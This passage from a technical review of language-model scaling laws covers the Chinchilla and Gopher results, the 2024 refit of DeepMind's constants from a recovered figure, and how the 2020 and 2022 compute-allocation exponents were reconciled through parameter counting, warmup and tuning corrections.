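Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 parts of the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources, that the researchers tested. They warned that a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have seen some of the test passages, so they put more weight on tests where this was less of a concern. One was MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects, equally well in two and worse in four. Its average accuracy of 67.6% was above the 63.4% that professional forecasters had predicted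 for the best model of June 2023, more than a year later.

In the 2022 formula, Gopher's size term is 0.05 nats and its data term is 0.22, so most of the loss that scaling could reduce came from training on too little text. Chinchilla's terms are 0.09 and 0.14, which makes its total about 0.05 nats lower than Gopher's. Under these constants, a model of the best size could have matched Gopher's predicted loss with less than a third of its compute.

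Chinchilla also differed from Gopher in its training method. DeepMind trained it with AdamW, a variant of the Adam method used for Gopher, and kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training. In a test of both setups on a model with 680 million parameters, Chinchilla's was clearly better. Some of Chinchilla's lead must therefore come from these changes, but the paper gives no estimate of how much.

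A smaller experiment avoids this problem. At 10²¹ FLOP, the 2020 law gave an optimal size of about 4.7 billion parameters, and the envelope method gave about 2.9 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models close to both sizes, with the same batch size, peak learning rate and ratio of depth to width. The smaller model reached a lower final loss, after training on about 21 tokens per parameter compared with 7 for the larger model.

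These experiments are good evidence that developers had been building models too large and training them on too little text, but much weaker evidence for the exact exponents. The formula fit gives a best size of about 40 billion parameters for Chinchilla's compute, but that model's predicted loss is only 0.003 nats below Chinchilla's, far less than the random variation of about 0.02 between runs. No single comparison at this scale could have shown whether 40 billion or 70 billion was right, and Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two large runs and none at sizes in between. Gopher was also not a strict test of the 2020 law, because under Kaplan's constants the same compute would have gone into a model of roughly 800 billion parameters. DeepMind had therefore already moved some way towards smaller models and more data.

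Chinchilla also needed only about a quarter as much compute as Gopher to generate each token, because this compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. The three methods do not account for this difference, since they minimise the loss for a given amount of training compute. A developer who expects heavy use therefore has a reason to train an even smaller model on more than 20 tokens per parameter.

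### Repeats on other data

Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the isoFLOP analysis on two parts of MassiveText: C4, a cleaned set of web pages, and computer code from GitHub. Using four compute budgets for each, they found allocation exponents of 0.50 for C4 and 0.53 for code. They concluded that the result does not depend on the dataset, provided that each text is used no more than once in training. The evidence supports this at least roughly for the allocation exponent, but it does not show that code and web pages have the same α, β or floor, because the isoFLOP method does not estimate them.

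The chip company Cerebras ran the first open check on a different dataset, the Pile. In *Cerebras-GPT*, Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023) trained seven models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted a power law with a floor to the models up to 6.7 billion parameters, and the loss of the 13-billion-parameter model came within 0.5% of the prediction.

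To check the ratio, Dey and colleagues trained their three smallest designs with different amounts of text. The best results came at 20 to 30 tokens per parameter, and the loss hardly changed between 20 and 40. Most of the differences were within 0.35%, the normal variation between repeated runs. They also used the isoFLOP curves of Hoffmann and colleagues to estimate how much the loss rises at ratios other than 20. By their formula, training with 40 tokens per parameter instead of 20 raises the loss at a given compute by about 0.3%, and training with 100 raises it by 1.5%. The check therefore supports a ratio in the low tens but does not single out 20.

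The other constants differed. The final law of Dey and colleagues has a compute exponent of 0.074 and a floor of 0.51 nats, compared with 0.155 and 1.69 from the 2022 formula. The floors should differ because the Pile contains different text and Cerebras used a different vocabulary. The trade-off between floor and slope may also explain part of the difference, since the largest Cerebras model's loss of 1.57 was still far above the fitted floor.

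### Explaining the gap with 2020

Hoffmann and colleagues gave two reasons why their allocation differed from Kaplan's. The first was the learning rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had read losses partway through long runs, which made short training look worse than it was. At a small compute budget, the larger models get the fewest tokens, so the distortion affects them most and the best size appears too small. At a large budget, the runs come closer to the end of the schedule and the distortion shrinks, so the best size seems to grow faster with compute than it does.

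The second reason was the size of the models. On logarithmic axes, the plot of best model size against compute curves slightly. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the first, middle and last thirds of the points on their envelope and found that the slope became shallower as compute grew. A study of mostly small models would therefore find a steeper slope than a study of larger ones, and extrapolating even the 2022 exponents to much higher compute might overestimate the best model size.

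This bend is a problem for the formula as well as for the forecast, because under C = 6ND the additive formula makes the best model size an exact power of compute, which rules out a bend. Either the formula is not quite right across the whole range, or something in the experiments, such as the tuning of the small models, changed with scale. Hoffmann and colleagues left the question to future work and used straight power laws for their projections, which extend to models of 10 trillion parameters.

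## 2024: the Chinchilla fit is redone from its own published figure

For Gopher's compute, the formula fit gave a best model size of about 40 billion parameters, while DeepMind's other two methods both gave more than 60 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the data. The formula fitted the small runs worst, and the Huber loss gives outliers little weight, so the large runs mostly determined the fit. Because the best model size grows more slowly at high compute, a fit determined mostly by large runs predicts a smaller best model.

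In April 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, found a simpler explanation for the disagreement between the methods. DeepMind's computer search for the constants had stopped too early. DeepMind had not released the losses of its individual runs, so they recovered them from a figure in the paper. When they redid the fit with the same formula and the same Huber loss, the disagreement largely disappeared.

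### Recovering the data

The figure is a scatter plot with a dot for each training run. A dot's position gives the model's size and training compute, and its colour gives the final loss. The file stores the plot as drawing instructions instead of pixels, so a short program could read the exact position and colour of every dot. Besiroglu and colleagues used the axis labels to convert positions into parameters and FLOP, and the colour bar to convert colours into losses. They calculated the number of tokens from C = 6ND. They recovered 245 of DeepMind's 400 or more runs.

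The figure's colour scale limits how precisely losses can be read from it. The scale has 256 colours spaced logarithmically over losses from 2 to 5, so neighbouring colours represent losses about 0.4% apart. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the readings are accurate to roughly 0.01 nats, which is smaller than the random variation of about 0.02 nats between training runs.

The axis for model size has no tick marks, so the researchers assumed that the middle of each label lines up with its value. The axis is logarithmic, so if all the labels are slightly too high or too low by the same amount, every model size is wrong by the same factor and every token count is wrong by the inverse of that factor. This error would change only the coefficients A and B, not the exponents.

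Besiroglu and colleagues left five outliers in the figure out of their main fit and reported a second fit that included them. These points represent large models trained with about 10¹⁹ FLOP on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some of their losses are up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute, and the reason is unclear.

### The two fits side by side

The table gives DeepMind's constants and both refits, with standard errors in brackets. A standard error measures how much a constant would typically vary if the researchers repeated the fit on new samples of runs. They estimated these errors by refitting the formula to each of 4,000 random samples drawn from the recovered data.

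| Constant | DeepMind, 2022 | Refit, 240 runs | Refit, all 245 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (floor) | 1.69 | 1.82 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.04) |
| A (size coefficient) | 406 | 482 (125) | 463 (145) |
| B (data coefficient) | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) | 12,530 (61,650) |
| α (size exponent) | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.02) |
| β (data exponent) | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.05) |

The constants for model size hardly changed. The floor and the data exponent β both rose by about four standard errors, far more than chance would explain. B rose by a factor of five, but that is only 1.3 standard errors because the data barely determine B. A slightly higher β requires a much higher B to give the same loss over the range of the experiments.

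The refit also raises the loss-compute exponent f from 0.155 to 0.178, so halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute instead of nearly 90. But the reducible loss is now smaller, because the floor is higher.

### Rounding, and a search that stopped early

Rounding was one of two separate faults that made DeepMind's constants fit the data badly. The paper prints the exponents α and β as 0.34 and 0.28, but Besiroglu and colleagues found more precise values, 0.3392 and 0.2849, in comments in the paper's source file. The difference of 0.0049 in β matters because β is an exponent on the token count D, which is very large. For 100 billion tokens, D^0.0049 is 1.13, so the rounded exponent makes the data term 13% too large and adds about 0.04 nats to the predicted loss. At Gopher's compute, the calculated optimum is 93 tokens per parameter with the rounded exponents and 59 with the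 precise ones.

The other fault was that the fitting program stopped too early. Such a program adjusts the constants in small steps and stops when further steps seem to make too little difference. The errors here were already tiny, since with DeepMind's settings for the Huber loss, a prediction that is 1% off adds only about 0.00001 to the total error. DeepMind also averaged these errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The same constants minimise the average and the sum, but the average over 400 runs is 400 times smaller, so the program stopped while the constants could still improve. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the lead authors of the 2022 paper, confirmed this explanation on Twitter after the first version of the replication came out.

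The replication compared the two faults using each fit's log-likelihood, the logarithm of how probable the recovered losses are under that fit. The printed constants scored 562, the precise ones 838 and the refit 880, where higher is better, so rounding caused most of the poor fit. With the missing decimals restored, a plot of the errors looks almost as good for DeepMind's constants as for the refit. The remaining gap of 42 has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶ of arising by chance, and it accounts for most of the disagreement with DeepMind's other two methods.

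Mlodozeniec and Frei also averaged the errors and left the search program's other settings at their defaults, which they describe as common practice. Their search missed the best fits, including the one for the runs recovered from DeepMind's figure, possibly in part because it stopped too early. Trying more starting points did not reliably help. On runs from Meta's Llama 3 models, a search from 32 starting points found a better fit than one from 3,125.

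### An interval that would have needed 600,000 runs

DeepMind reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the allocation exponent *a*. It got this range by refitting the formula to 100 random samples, each containing 80% of the runs, and taking the middle 80% of the results. The range does not include 0.4565, the value that the paper's own unrounded exponents give.

Besiroglu and colleagues found a standard error of 0.018 for *a*. The middle 80% of a normal distribution is about 2.56 standard errors wide, so their 80% range is about 0.05 wide, 50 times the width of DeepMind's (0.001). Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so a range 50 times narrower needs 50², or 2,500, times as many runs, which is 600,000 instead of 240. The unrounded width of 0.046 gives about 500,000. DeepMind had only 400 to 500 runs.

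Early stopping also explains the narrow range. For each random sample, the search barely moved from its starting point, so all 100 samples gave nearly the same constants. The range therefore gave almost no information about how well the data determined those constants.

### The advice at Gopher's budget

The formula N = G × (C / 6)^a gives the best model size N for a compute budget C. The table shows the results for the unrounded 2022 constants and for the refit to 240 runs, both at the 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP that Gopher and Chinchilla each used and at a budget about 170 times larger.

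| | 2022 constants | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation exponent *a* | 0.456 | 0.513 |
| Factor G | 1.30 | 0.12 |
| **5.76 × 10²³ FLOP:** best size | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Training tokens | 2.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 59 | 18 |
| **10²⁶ FLOP:** best size | 420 billion | 1.0 trillion |
| Training tokens | 39 trillion | 16 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 93 | 16 |

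At Gopher's compute budget, the optimal model under the refit is almost exactly the one DeepMind built, with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The refit also agrees with the envelope and isoFLOP methods, within its uncertainty. Besiroglu and colleagues took this as further evidence for their constants. The agreement also counts against DeepMind's explanation for the mismatch, because Besiroglu and colleagues used the same formula and Huber loss.

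With the 2022 constants, the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises with compute, but with the refit it falls by about 6% for every tenfold increase in compute. The direction depends on whether α is larger than β. The refit puts them only 0.018 apart, with a standard error of 0.02 on each, so the data are not enough to tell whether the ratio rises or falls. For budgets of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter was consistent with the replication's fit.

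According to the refit, training the 40-billion-parameter model wrongly recommended for Gopher's compute budget would give a loss only 0.003 nats above the best possible. A model of the best size could reach the same loss with about 11% less compute. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the reduction would be about 23%.

The close match with Chinchilla depends partly on leaving out the five strange runs. The replication reports that including them gives a best ratio of 25.6 tokens per parameter, and that its conclusions therefore hold either way. But the constants it prints for all 245 runs give that ratio only at about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At Gopher's budget, they give a model of about 120 billion parameters and 6 tokens per parameter. Czech and colleagues got similar exponents when they fitted the 217 recovered runs below 10²¹ FLOP. Their β was 0.459 when they compared losses directly and 0.443 when they compared logarithms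 of losses, as DeepMind had done.

Leaving the five runs out is reasonable, because no developer would choose 0.4 tokens per parameter and the formula may not hold there. The constants fitted to all 245 runs are also much less certain, so the resulting ratio of 6 tokens per parameter is a weak estimate. Still, including those five runs, 2% of the total, changes the recommended ratio by a factor of three, about as much as correcting the search did.

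### Similar losses, different advice

The constants differ much more than the losses they predict. The next table splits the predicted loss into its three parts for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, which is well within the range of DeepMind's experiments, and for Chinchilla, which is far outside it.

| | 1 billion, 2022 constants | 1 billion, refit | Chinchilla, 2022 constants | Chinchilla, refit |
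|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.82 | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Size term | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Data term | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Total | 2.53 | 2.53 | 1.92 | 1.97 |

For the smaller model, the two totals agree to within 0.001 nats because the refit's floor is 0.12 nats higher and its data term is 0.12 nats lower. The refit's B is five times larger, but the data term falls because B is divided by a higher power of D. At 20 billion tokens, D^β is nearly seven times larger than in the original fit.

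The recommended model size depends on how the fit splits the loss among the floor, the size term and the data term. The floor is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect which size is best. If the fit assigns 0.12 nats to the data term rather than the floor, it favors training a smaller model on more tokens, because more text reduces the data term but not the floor. A set of constants can therefore predict losses almost perfectly within the range of the experiments and still lead to a poor division of compute between model size and data.

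The two fits' loss predictions for Chinchilla differ by about 0.05 nats, or less than 3%, although B differs fivefold and the recommended ratio threefold. That is a small gap for such a distant extrapolation, but it is about as large as the advantage over Gopher that the 2022 constants predict for Chinchilla. The refit cuts that predicted advantage to 0.03 nats and raises the compute that a model of the best size would need to match Gopher from less than a third of Gopher's to a little over 40%.

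By 2024 other researchers had used the 2022 constants for many purposes. Besiroglu and colleagues list work on the cost of running trained models, the carbon emissions of training and the design of a small open model called TeenyTinyLlama, along with several of Epoch AI's own studies. These researchers needed the formula because it predicts the loss for any combination of size and data, while the other two methods only describe models of the best size.

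A widely read blog post, *chinchilla's wild implications*, had used the 2022 constants to argue that developers might be running out of text. The refit weakens that argument without refuting it. With unlimited text, the loss of a model of Chinchilla's size would fall by 0.08 nats under the refit, compared with 0.14 under the 2022 constants.

### Later checks of the data and the parameter counts

Eleven days after the replication appeared, the blog *Shape of Code* (2024) reported errors in the replication's data extraction. Even without those errors, a critic could ask whether the wide uncertainty came from DeepMind's runs or from reading colours off a plot.

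Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, addressed this with a more precise method. They wrote a program that reads coordinates directly from a PDF and tested it on figures whose data are public. On a plot of Planck space telescope measurements, it recovered the published values to about one part in a billion. They then applied it to DeepMind's isoFLOP figure, which shows loss as height instead of colour. The axis labels limit the precision to three or four significant figures, which is still better than the colours allow.

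The program recovered 115 runs. Fitting the same formula to them gave an allocation exponent of about 0.50, and resampling as DeepMind described gave a range about 0.045 wide. Both results agree closely with the replication, so neither the colours nor the different resampling method can explain why the replication's range was so much wider than DeepMind's. This checks only the fitting, because both studies used DeepMind's experiments, and new training runs could still give a different exponent.

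Sun and Xiao also reproduced the narrow range by starting the search for each random sample from the constants already fitted to the full data. They call this a common shortcut and an innocent explanation. It fits with Borgeaud's account, since the shortcut should do little harm if the search runs to the end, but a search that stops early returns the starting constants almost unchanged.

Another possible source of error was the parameter counts. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the standard counting formula reproduced 44 of the 50 model sizes DeepMind had listed if it counted five tables of weights instead of four in each attention layer, the part of a Transformer that combines information from different tokens. The other six sizes still differed from DeepMind's figures by up to 8.7%.

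When Schaeffer and colleagues ran the replication's code with each set of parameter counts, none of the five fitted constants changed significantly. For every tenfold increase in compute, the best ratio of tokens to parameters fell by 1.2 with the listed sizes and by 0.6 with the standard formula, but the uncertainty was too large to tell these trends apart.

They then altered the parameter counts to see how large an error it would take to change the result. Random errors mainly made the constants less certain. Adding or subtracting the same number of parameters for every model affected the fit more. Shifting every count by up to 40 million in either direction, nearly the full size of the smallest model (42 million), gave values from 0.20 to 0.48 for α and from 1.57 to 1.90 for the floor, while β stayed about the same.

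Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that Chinchilla's advice is robust, which is true for errors the size of the actual discrepancies. But at one extreme of their test, the best ratio of tokens to parameters would roughly halve with every tenfold increase in compute, and at the other it would rise by more than a third. Leaving embeddings out of the parameter count can cause this kind of error in practice.

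## 2024: why the 2020 and 2022 studies disagreed

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows with compute as C^0.73. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at about 0.50. For a thousandfold increase in compute, the best model would be 155 times larger under the first exponent and 32 times larger under the second. The refit of DeepMind's formula made the results of the three 2022 methods consistent with each other, but it did not explain their larger disagreement with the 2020 result.

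Two groups independently explained the disagreement in June 2024. Pearce and Song, working mostly with algebra, calculated what Kaplan's method would have found if models followed the Chinchilla formula. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, did more than 900 training runs, first reproducing the 2020 result and then correcting the setup one step at a time. Both groups got an exponent close to 0.5, and both traced much of the error to the parameters that Kaplan and colleagues had left out of their count.

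### Counting without embeddings

A Transformer's embedding table has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so its size is the vocabulary multiplied by the width of the model. The rest of the model grows with its depth and with the square of its width. If depth and width grow together, the rest grows as the cube of the width, and the table grows only as the cube root of the rest. Pearce and Song therefore write

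N_total = N_rest + ω × N_rest^(1/3)

where N_rest is the number of parameters outside the embeddings, which is what the 2020 study called model size. They fitted ω to DeepMind's list of model sizes and got 47,491. When they let the fit choose the power as well, it came out at 0.34, very close to a third. The two parts of the model are equal at about 10 million parameters each.

Their next step was to put this expression into the Chinchilla formula. If C_rest = 6 × N_rest × D is the compute by Kaplan's count, the loss is

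L = E + A / (N_rest + ω × N_rest^(1/3))^α + B × (6 × N_rest / C_rest)^β

They then solved for the N_rest that gives the lowest loss at each C_rest. On logarithmic axes, the result is a curve whose slope changes with model size, so it is not a power law. The table gives the slope at several sizes, calculated from their expression with the refitted constants.

| Parameters outside embeddings | Share of all parameters in embeddings | Local allocation exponent |
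|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 5% | 0.54 |
| 10 billion | 1% | 0.52 |

Below a million parameters the exponent falls again, towards 0.76. For very large models it settles at 0.51, the value the formula gives when all parameters are counted.

The slope is too steep for small models partly because leaving the last layer out of the parameter count widens the range of model sizes. Porian and colleagues' models range from 5.2 million to 902 million parameters, or 174-fold, when the count includes the last layer, which is as large as the embedding table. Without that layer they range from 0.33 million to 826 million, or 2,500-fold, which is 14 times wider. The range of estimated compute also widens by a factor of 14. If the true exponent is 0.50, this alone raises the apparent exponent to about 0.60.

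Counting only parameters outside the embeddings also changes which model size looks best. At a fixed compute budget, a larger model trains on less text, so the extra parameters have to lower the loss enough to make up for that. In a very small model, 1% more parameters outside the embeddings adds only about a third of a per cent to the total, so the loss barely improves and a smaller model trained on more text looks better. In a large model, the same increase adds nearly 1% to the total. The recommended size is therefore too small at low budgets and about right at high ones, which makes the best size seem to grow faster with compute than it does.

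Finally, Pearce and Song simulated the training curves of 20 models with 790 to 1.58 billion parameters outside the embeddings, roughly the range of the 2020 study. They fitted a straight line to the best model at each compute budget, as Hoffmann and colleagues had done. The allocation exponent was 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with the original 2022 constants, compared with Kaplan's 0.73.

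This calculation applies the formula to models far smaller than those it was fitted to, which had tens of millions of parameters or more. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that even within the fitted range, the additive formula has systematic errors where model size and the amount of training data are most out of balance. However, the result does not depend on the smallest models, since the same expression gives an average exponent of about 0.71 between 1 million and 1 billion parameters. The simulation also assumes DeepMind's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. With the 2020 study's 50,257 tokens, embeddings would make up half the model at about 21 million non-embedding parameters instead of about 10 million, so the distortion would reach larger models.

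Pearce and Song tested the idea by training five models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters, on a collection of books. Counting every parameter when measuring model size and compute gave an exponent of 0.49, while leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74 from the same runs. The models were tiny and read only 16 tokens at a time, but the experiment shows that small models are not a problem in themselves, because the exponent matched DeepMind's when every parameter was counted.

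### Correcting the 2020 setup step by step

Porian and colleagues trained models of 16 sizes on two datasets. OpenWebText2 resembles the text Kaplan and colleagues used, and RefinedWeb resembles the web pages that made up about half of DeepMind's training data. They used an isoFLOP curve to find the best model size at each of 12 compute budgets, up to 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Porian and colleagues first tried to reproduce the exponent of 0.88 from the 2020 paper. Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.88 in their runs, then arrived at the published 0.73 by estimating how much compute each run would have needed with smaller batches. Porian and colleagues copied the original batch size and learning rate schedule, left the last layer out of the count, and got exponents of 0.86 and 0.84. They then made the corrections below. Each row keeps the corrections above it, except that the last row removes the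 learning rate decay.

| Setup | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of 2020 | 0.864 | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer counted | 0.699 | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer tuned for each size, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

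The last layer of a language model turns its internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This takes a multiplication and an addition for each entry in a table as large as the embeddings. Kaplan and colleagues listed this operation in their table of compute estimates but left it out of the total. Leaving it out omits 93.5% of the size of the smallest model that Porian and colleagues trained, and 8.4% of the size of the largest.

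The warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. The 2020 study always used a warmup of 3,000 updates, or 1.57 billion tokens. At the lowest budget in the new study, a model with 5 million parameters can train on only about 0.4 billion tokens, so the run ends a quarter of the way through that warmup. The best model at such a budget is even smaller, because it can train on more tokens and get further into the warmup. At higher budgets the problem disappears, so the best model size appears to grow quickly as the budget rises. Porian and colleagues instead made the warmup's length in tokens equal to the model's parameter count. In a test on a model with 108 million parameters, warmups from a quarter to eight times that length all gave a loss within 0.02 nats of the best.

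The remaining correction was to tune the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. With 524,288 tokens in every update, the same small model gets fewer than 800 updates at the lowest budget. Porian and colleagues ran 642 more training runs to find good settings for each model size. They used about 41,000 tokens per update for their smallest model and 1.3 million for their largest, and the smallest model's learning rate was more than five times the largest's. The optimizer also averages the squares of the gradients, which measure how the loss responds to a small change in each parameter. Small batches make these squares noisier, so they also had to change β₂, which sets how many updates the average covers.

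With all this in place, the fit on RefinedWeb predicted a best model size for Chinchilla's compute within 15% of the size DeepMind used, an extrapolation of more than 20,000-fold in compute. However, the tuning runs all used 20 tokens per parameter, which might have favoured the Chinchilla ratio. Porian and colleagues used the same runs to estimate the effect of ideal tuning at every ratio. It would have changed the exponent by less than 0.032, moving it further from Kaplan's value.

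The effect of each correction could depend on the order in which the corrections are made, but one further experiment suggests that the order matters little for tuning. When Porian and colleagues tuned the optimizer but kept the long warmup and the incomplete count, the exponent was 0.717. Tuning therefore lowers the exponent by about 0.12 as the first correction and by about 0.11 as the last, measured from the run without decay. The 0.717 is also close to the published 0.73, which shows that Kaplan and colleagues had adjusted for batch size rather well. The error in the 0.73 came mainly from the count and the warmup.

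These two problems probably also raised the exponents of 0.64 to 0.75 that Henighan and colleagues found for images, video and mathematics. Henighan and colleagues had tuned their small models but used the same count and a long warmup. Porian and colleagues got a similar value when they combined those choices.

### The learning rate explanation of 2022

Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the disagreement to the 2020 study's use of the same long learning rate schedule for all its runs, which made short training look less effective than it was.

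DeepMind's premise about the learning-rate schedule was right, but it explains little of the gap. In the new experiments, the best run never used more than 10 billion tokens. On a schedule that takes 131 billion tokens to reach zero, the learning rate has fallen by less than 1.5% at that point. All the competing models had in effect trained at a constant rate, so none had an advantage. When Porian and colleagues matched the decay to each run, the exponent moved only from 0.60 to 0.57, and their final setup reached 0.50 with no decay. Pearce and Song also found little effect in their tiny models. A constant rate gave an exponent of 0.49, one decaying schedule per model (Kaplan's practice) gave 0.46, and six schedules of different lengths (DeepMind's practice) gave 0.49. Switching from Kaplan's practice to DeepMind's therefore raised the exponent slightly, whereas the 2022 explanation required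 it to fall.

Porian and colleagues found that learning-rate decay still lowered the loss substantially, and that the benefit persisted as compute grew. Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that a badly matched schedule raises the loss, but they had not shown that it changes which model size is best.

If "schedule" also covers the warmup, the 2022 explanation was partly correct. Porian and colleagues rejected this reading because DeepMind's supporting experiment varied only the decay.

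### How far the two diagnoses agree

The two groups describe the missing parameters differently. Pearce and Song count the embeddings because they hold useful information about words, while Porian and colleagues count the last layer because it takes compute. They add almost the same number of parameters, since each adds one table the size of the vocabulary times the width, and the 2020 models used a single table for both the embeddings and the last layer. Both groups also found that a poorly chosen learning rate raises the exponent. In Pearce and Song's experiments, using one learning rate for all model sizes gave an exponent of 0.58 instead of 0.49.

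The two 2024 studies differ over how much the count explains. In Pearce and Song's simulation, it accounts for slightly more than the entire gap between 0.51 and Kaplan's 0.73, leaving nothing for the warmup to explain. In the training runs, correcting the count lowered the exponent by 0.13 to 0.17, and correcting the warmup lowered it by another 0.10. The training runs are stronger evidence because they changed one thing at a time in real models, at about the compute of the 2020 study and roughly a thousand times that of Pearce and Song's experiments. The simulation is still valuable because it showed, without any new training, that the two published laws could be nearly compatible.

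Neither study tests the exponent at large scale. The largest budget in Porian and colleagues' isoFLOP curves was less than a hundredth of DeepMind's largest, and at DeepMind's scale a fixed warmup or an embedding table left out of the count hardly matters. The result from Porian and colleagues confirms that careful small experiments agree with the 2022 study, but not that an exponent of 0.50 holds for the largest models.

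### Total loss and reducible loss

The 2020 exponent for how fast loss falls with compute is also not directly comparable with the later ones. It was 0.050 and describes the total loss, while the Chinchilla formula gives 0.155 or 0.178 for the reducible loss.

To compare them, start from the law with a floor, L = E + K / C^f. Its derivative is

dL/dC = −f × K / C^(f + 1) = −f × (L − E) / C

Multiplying the derivative by C/L gives the slope on logarithmic axes:

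slope = −f × (L − E) / L

The slope of the total loss is therefore f times the reducible share of the loss. The next table uses the refitted values, f = 0.178 and E = 1.817, and omits the slope's minus sign. The compute figures assume the optimal model size.

| Loss | Approximate compute (FLOP) | Reducible share | Slope of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.50 | 1 × 10¹⁸ | 48% | 0.086 |
| 3.00 | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 39% | 0.070 |
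| 2.50 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 27% | 0.049 |
| 2.20 | 4 × 10²¹ | 17% | 0.031 |
| 1.97 | 7 × 10²³ | 8% | 0.014 |

At a loss of 2.5, an exponent of 0.178 for the reducible loss and one of about 0.05 for the total loss describe the same curve. At a loss of 1.97, close to the refit's prediction for Chinchilla, the exponent for the total loss is less than a third as large.

The way Kaplan and colleagues counted compute helps to explain why such a bent curve looked straight in 2020. Without the embeddings, small models seem to use less compute than they do, which flattens the steep early part of the curve. A power law without a floor then fits well over the range of the 2020 models. Pearce and Song fitted such a law to their simulated models and got exponents of 0.066 and 0.069, fairly near the 0.057 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured before adjusting for batch size. A law with a floor fits better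 when all the compute is included.

The mistakes also partly cancelled. In the experiments of Porian and colleagues, the long warmup and the large batches each raised the loss of small models by up to 0.5 nats, while leaving the last layer out of the compute count made those models appear to use less compute than they did. The flawed and corrected setups gave nearly the same curve of loss against compute. Porian and colleagues say this may be a coincidence, but it shows that a study can get the loss about right and the best model size badly wrong.

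The two laws conflict when developers extrapolate them. The 2020 law is a pure power law, so it predicts that ten times the compute always lowers the loss by 11%. The refit curve flattens, and at a loss of 1.97 the same increase in compute lowers the loss by less than 3%.

The refitted floor does not transfer directly to OpenAI's models, because the studies used different text and vocabularies. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* gives GPT-3's law as L = 2.57 / C^0.048, with C in petaflop-days. At GPT-3's full compute, this law gives a loss of about 1.73 nats per token, which is below the refit's floor of 1.82, and the GPT-3 runs had shown little sign of flattening. The algebra shows that exponents of 0.05 and 0.178 can be compatible, but not that the 2020 curve was about to bend where DeepMind's did.

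The same paper compares exponents from about ten earlier studies, several of them read off published graphs. Most of those fitted without a floor lie between 0.048 and 0.056. Exponents for the reducible loss are much more scattered. Porian and colleagues found about 0.1 in their tuned runs, and the paper's own runs give 0.074, far below the values from DeepMind's data. The scatter comes partly from the choice of floor and partly from how compute is counted. In the paper's own runs, holding the floor close to zero gives an exponent of 0.048, a floor of 0.37 gives 0.055 and one of 0.89 gives 0.068. Leaving the embeddings out of the compute count lowers the best-fitting exponent from 0.074 to 0.065.

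### Errors, conventions and better training

It was a mistake to leave the last layer out of the compute count, to use the same warmup for every run and to train small models with very large batches. A developer who followed the resulting advice would have wasted compute. All three errors changed the exponent because they had a large effect on small models and almost none on large ones. An error of the same percentage at every size would have changed only the coefficient. For example, both the 2020 count and the corrected one omit part of the compute used by attention. Including it added 10% to 21% to the counted size of each model that Porian and colleagues trained, but left their exponents nearly unchanged.

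Whether to count the input embeddings in a model's size is a convention, since looking up a row in a table takes almost no compute. Kaplan and colleagues left them out because doing so put models of different depths on one curve. Reporting the slope of the total loss instead of the exponent of the reducible loss is also a convention, as long as nobody extrapolates the slope far beyond the data. Pearce and Song recommend counting all parameters and always fitting a loss floor, but they list some later studies that leave out the embeddings and others that fit no floor.

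Matching the learning rate decay to the length of each run is a better way to train, so it belongs in neither group. It lowers the loss but barely changes the best division of compute. DeepMind's study also used different text and a different vocabulary from OpenAI's, which changed what the loss measures rather than correcting an error. The two studies' loss floors and coefficients would therefore differ even if neither had made mistakes.

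## 2022 to 2025: training data moves the curves and the best token ratio

Measuring how the training text alone affects the fitted constants requires training the same models on several datasets. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) did this in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* with six datasets, some made up entirely of computer code and others with almost none. They trained 88 models on each dataset, using the same design, vocabulary and training settings. The models had 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters and used up to 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

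### One recipe on six datasets

The table gives the Chinchilla formula's constants, fitted separately to each dataset. The last column gives the allocation exponent from a second formula, Kaplan's joint formula with an added loss floor.

| Training text | Floor E | α | β | *a*, Chinchilla formula | *a*, second formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb (web pages) | 2.15 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
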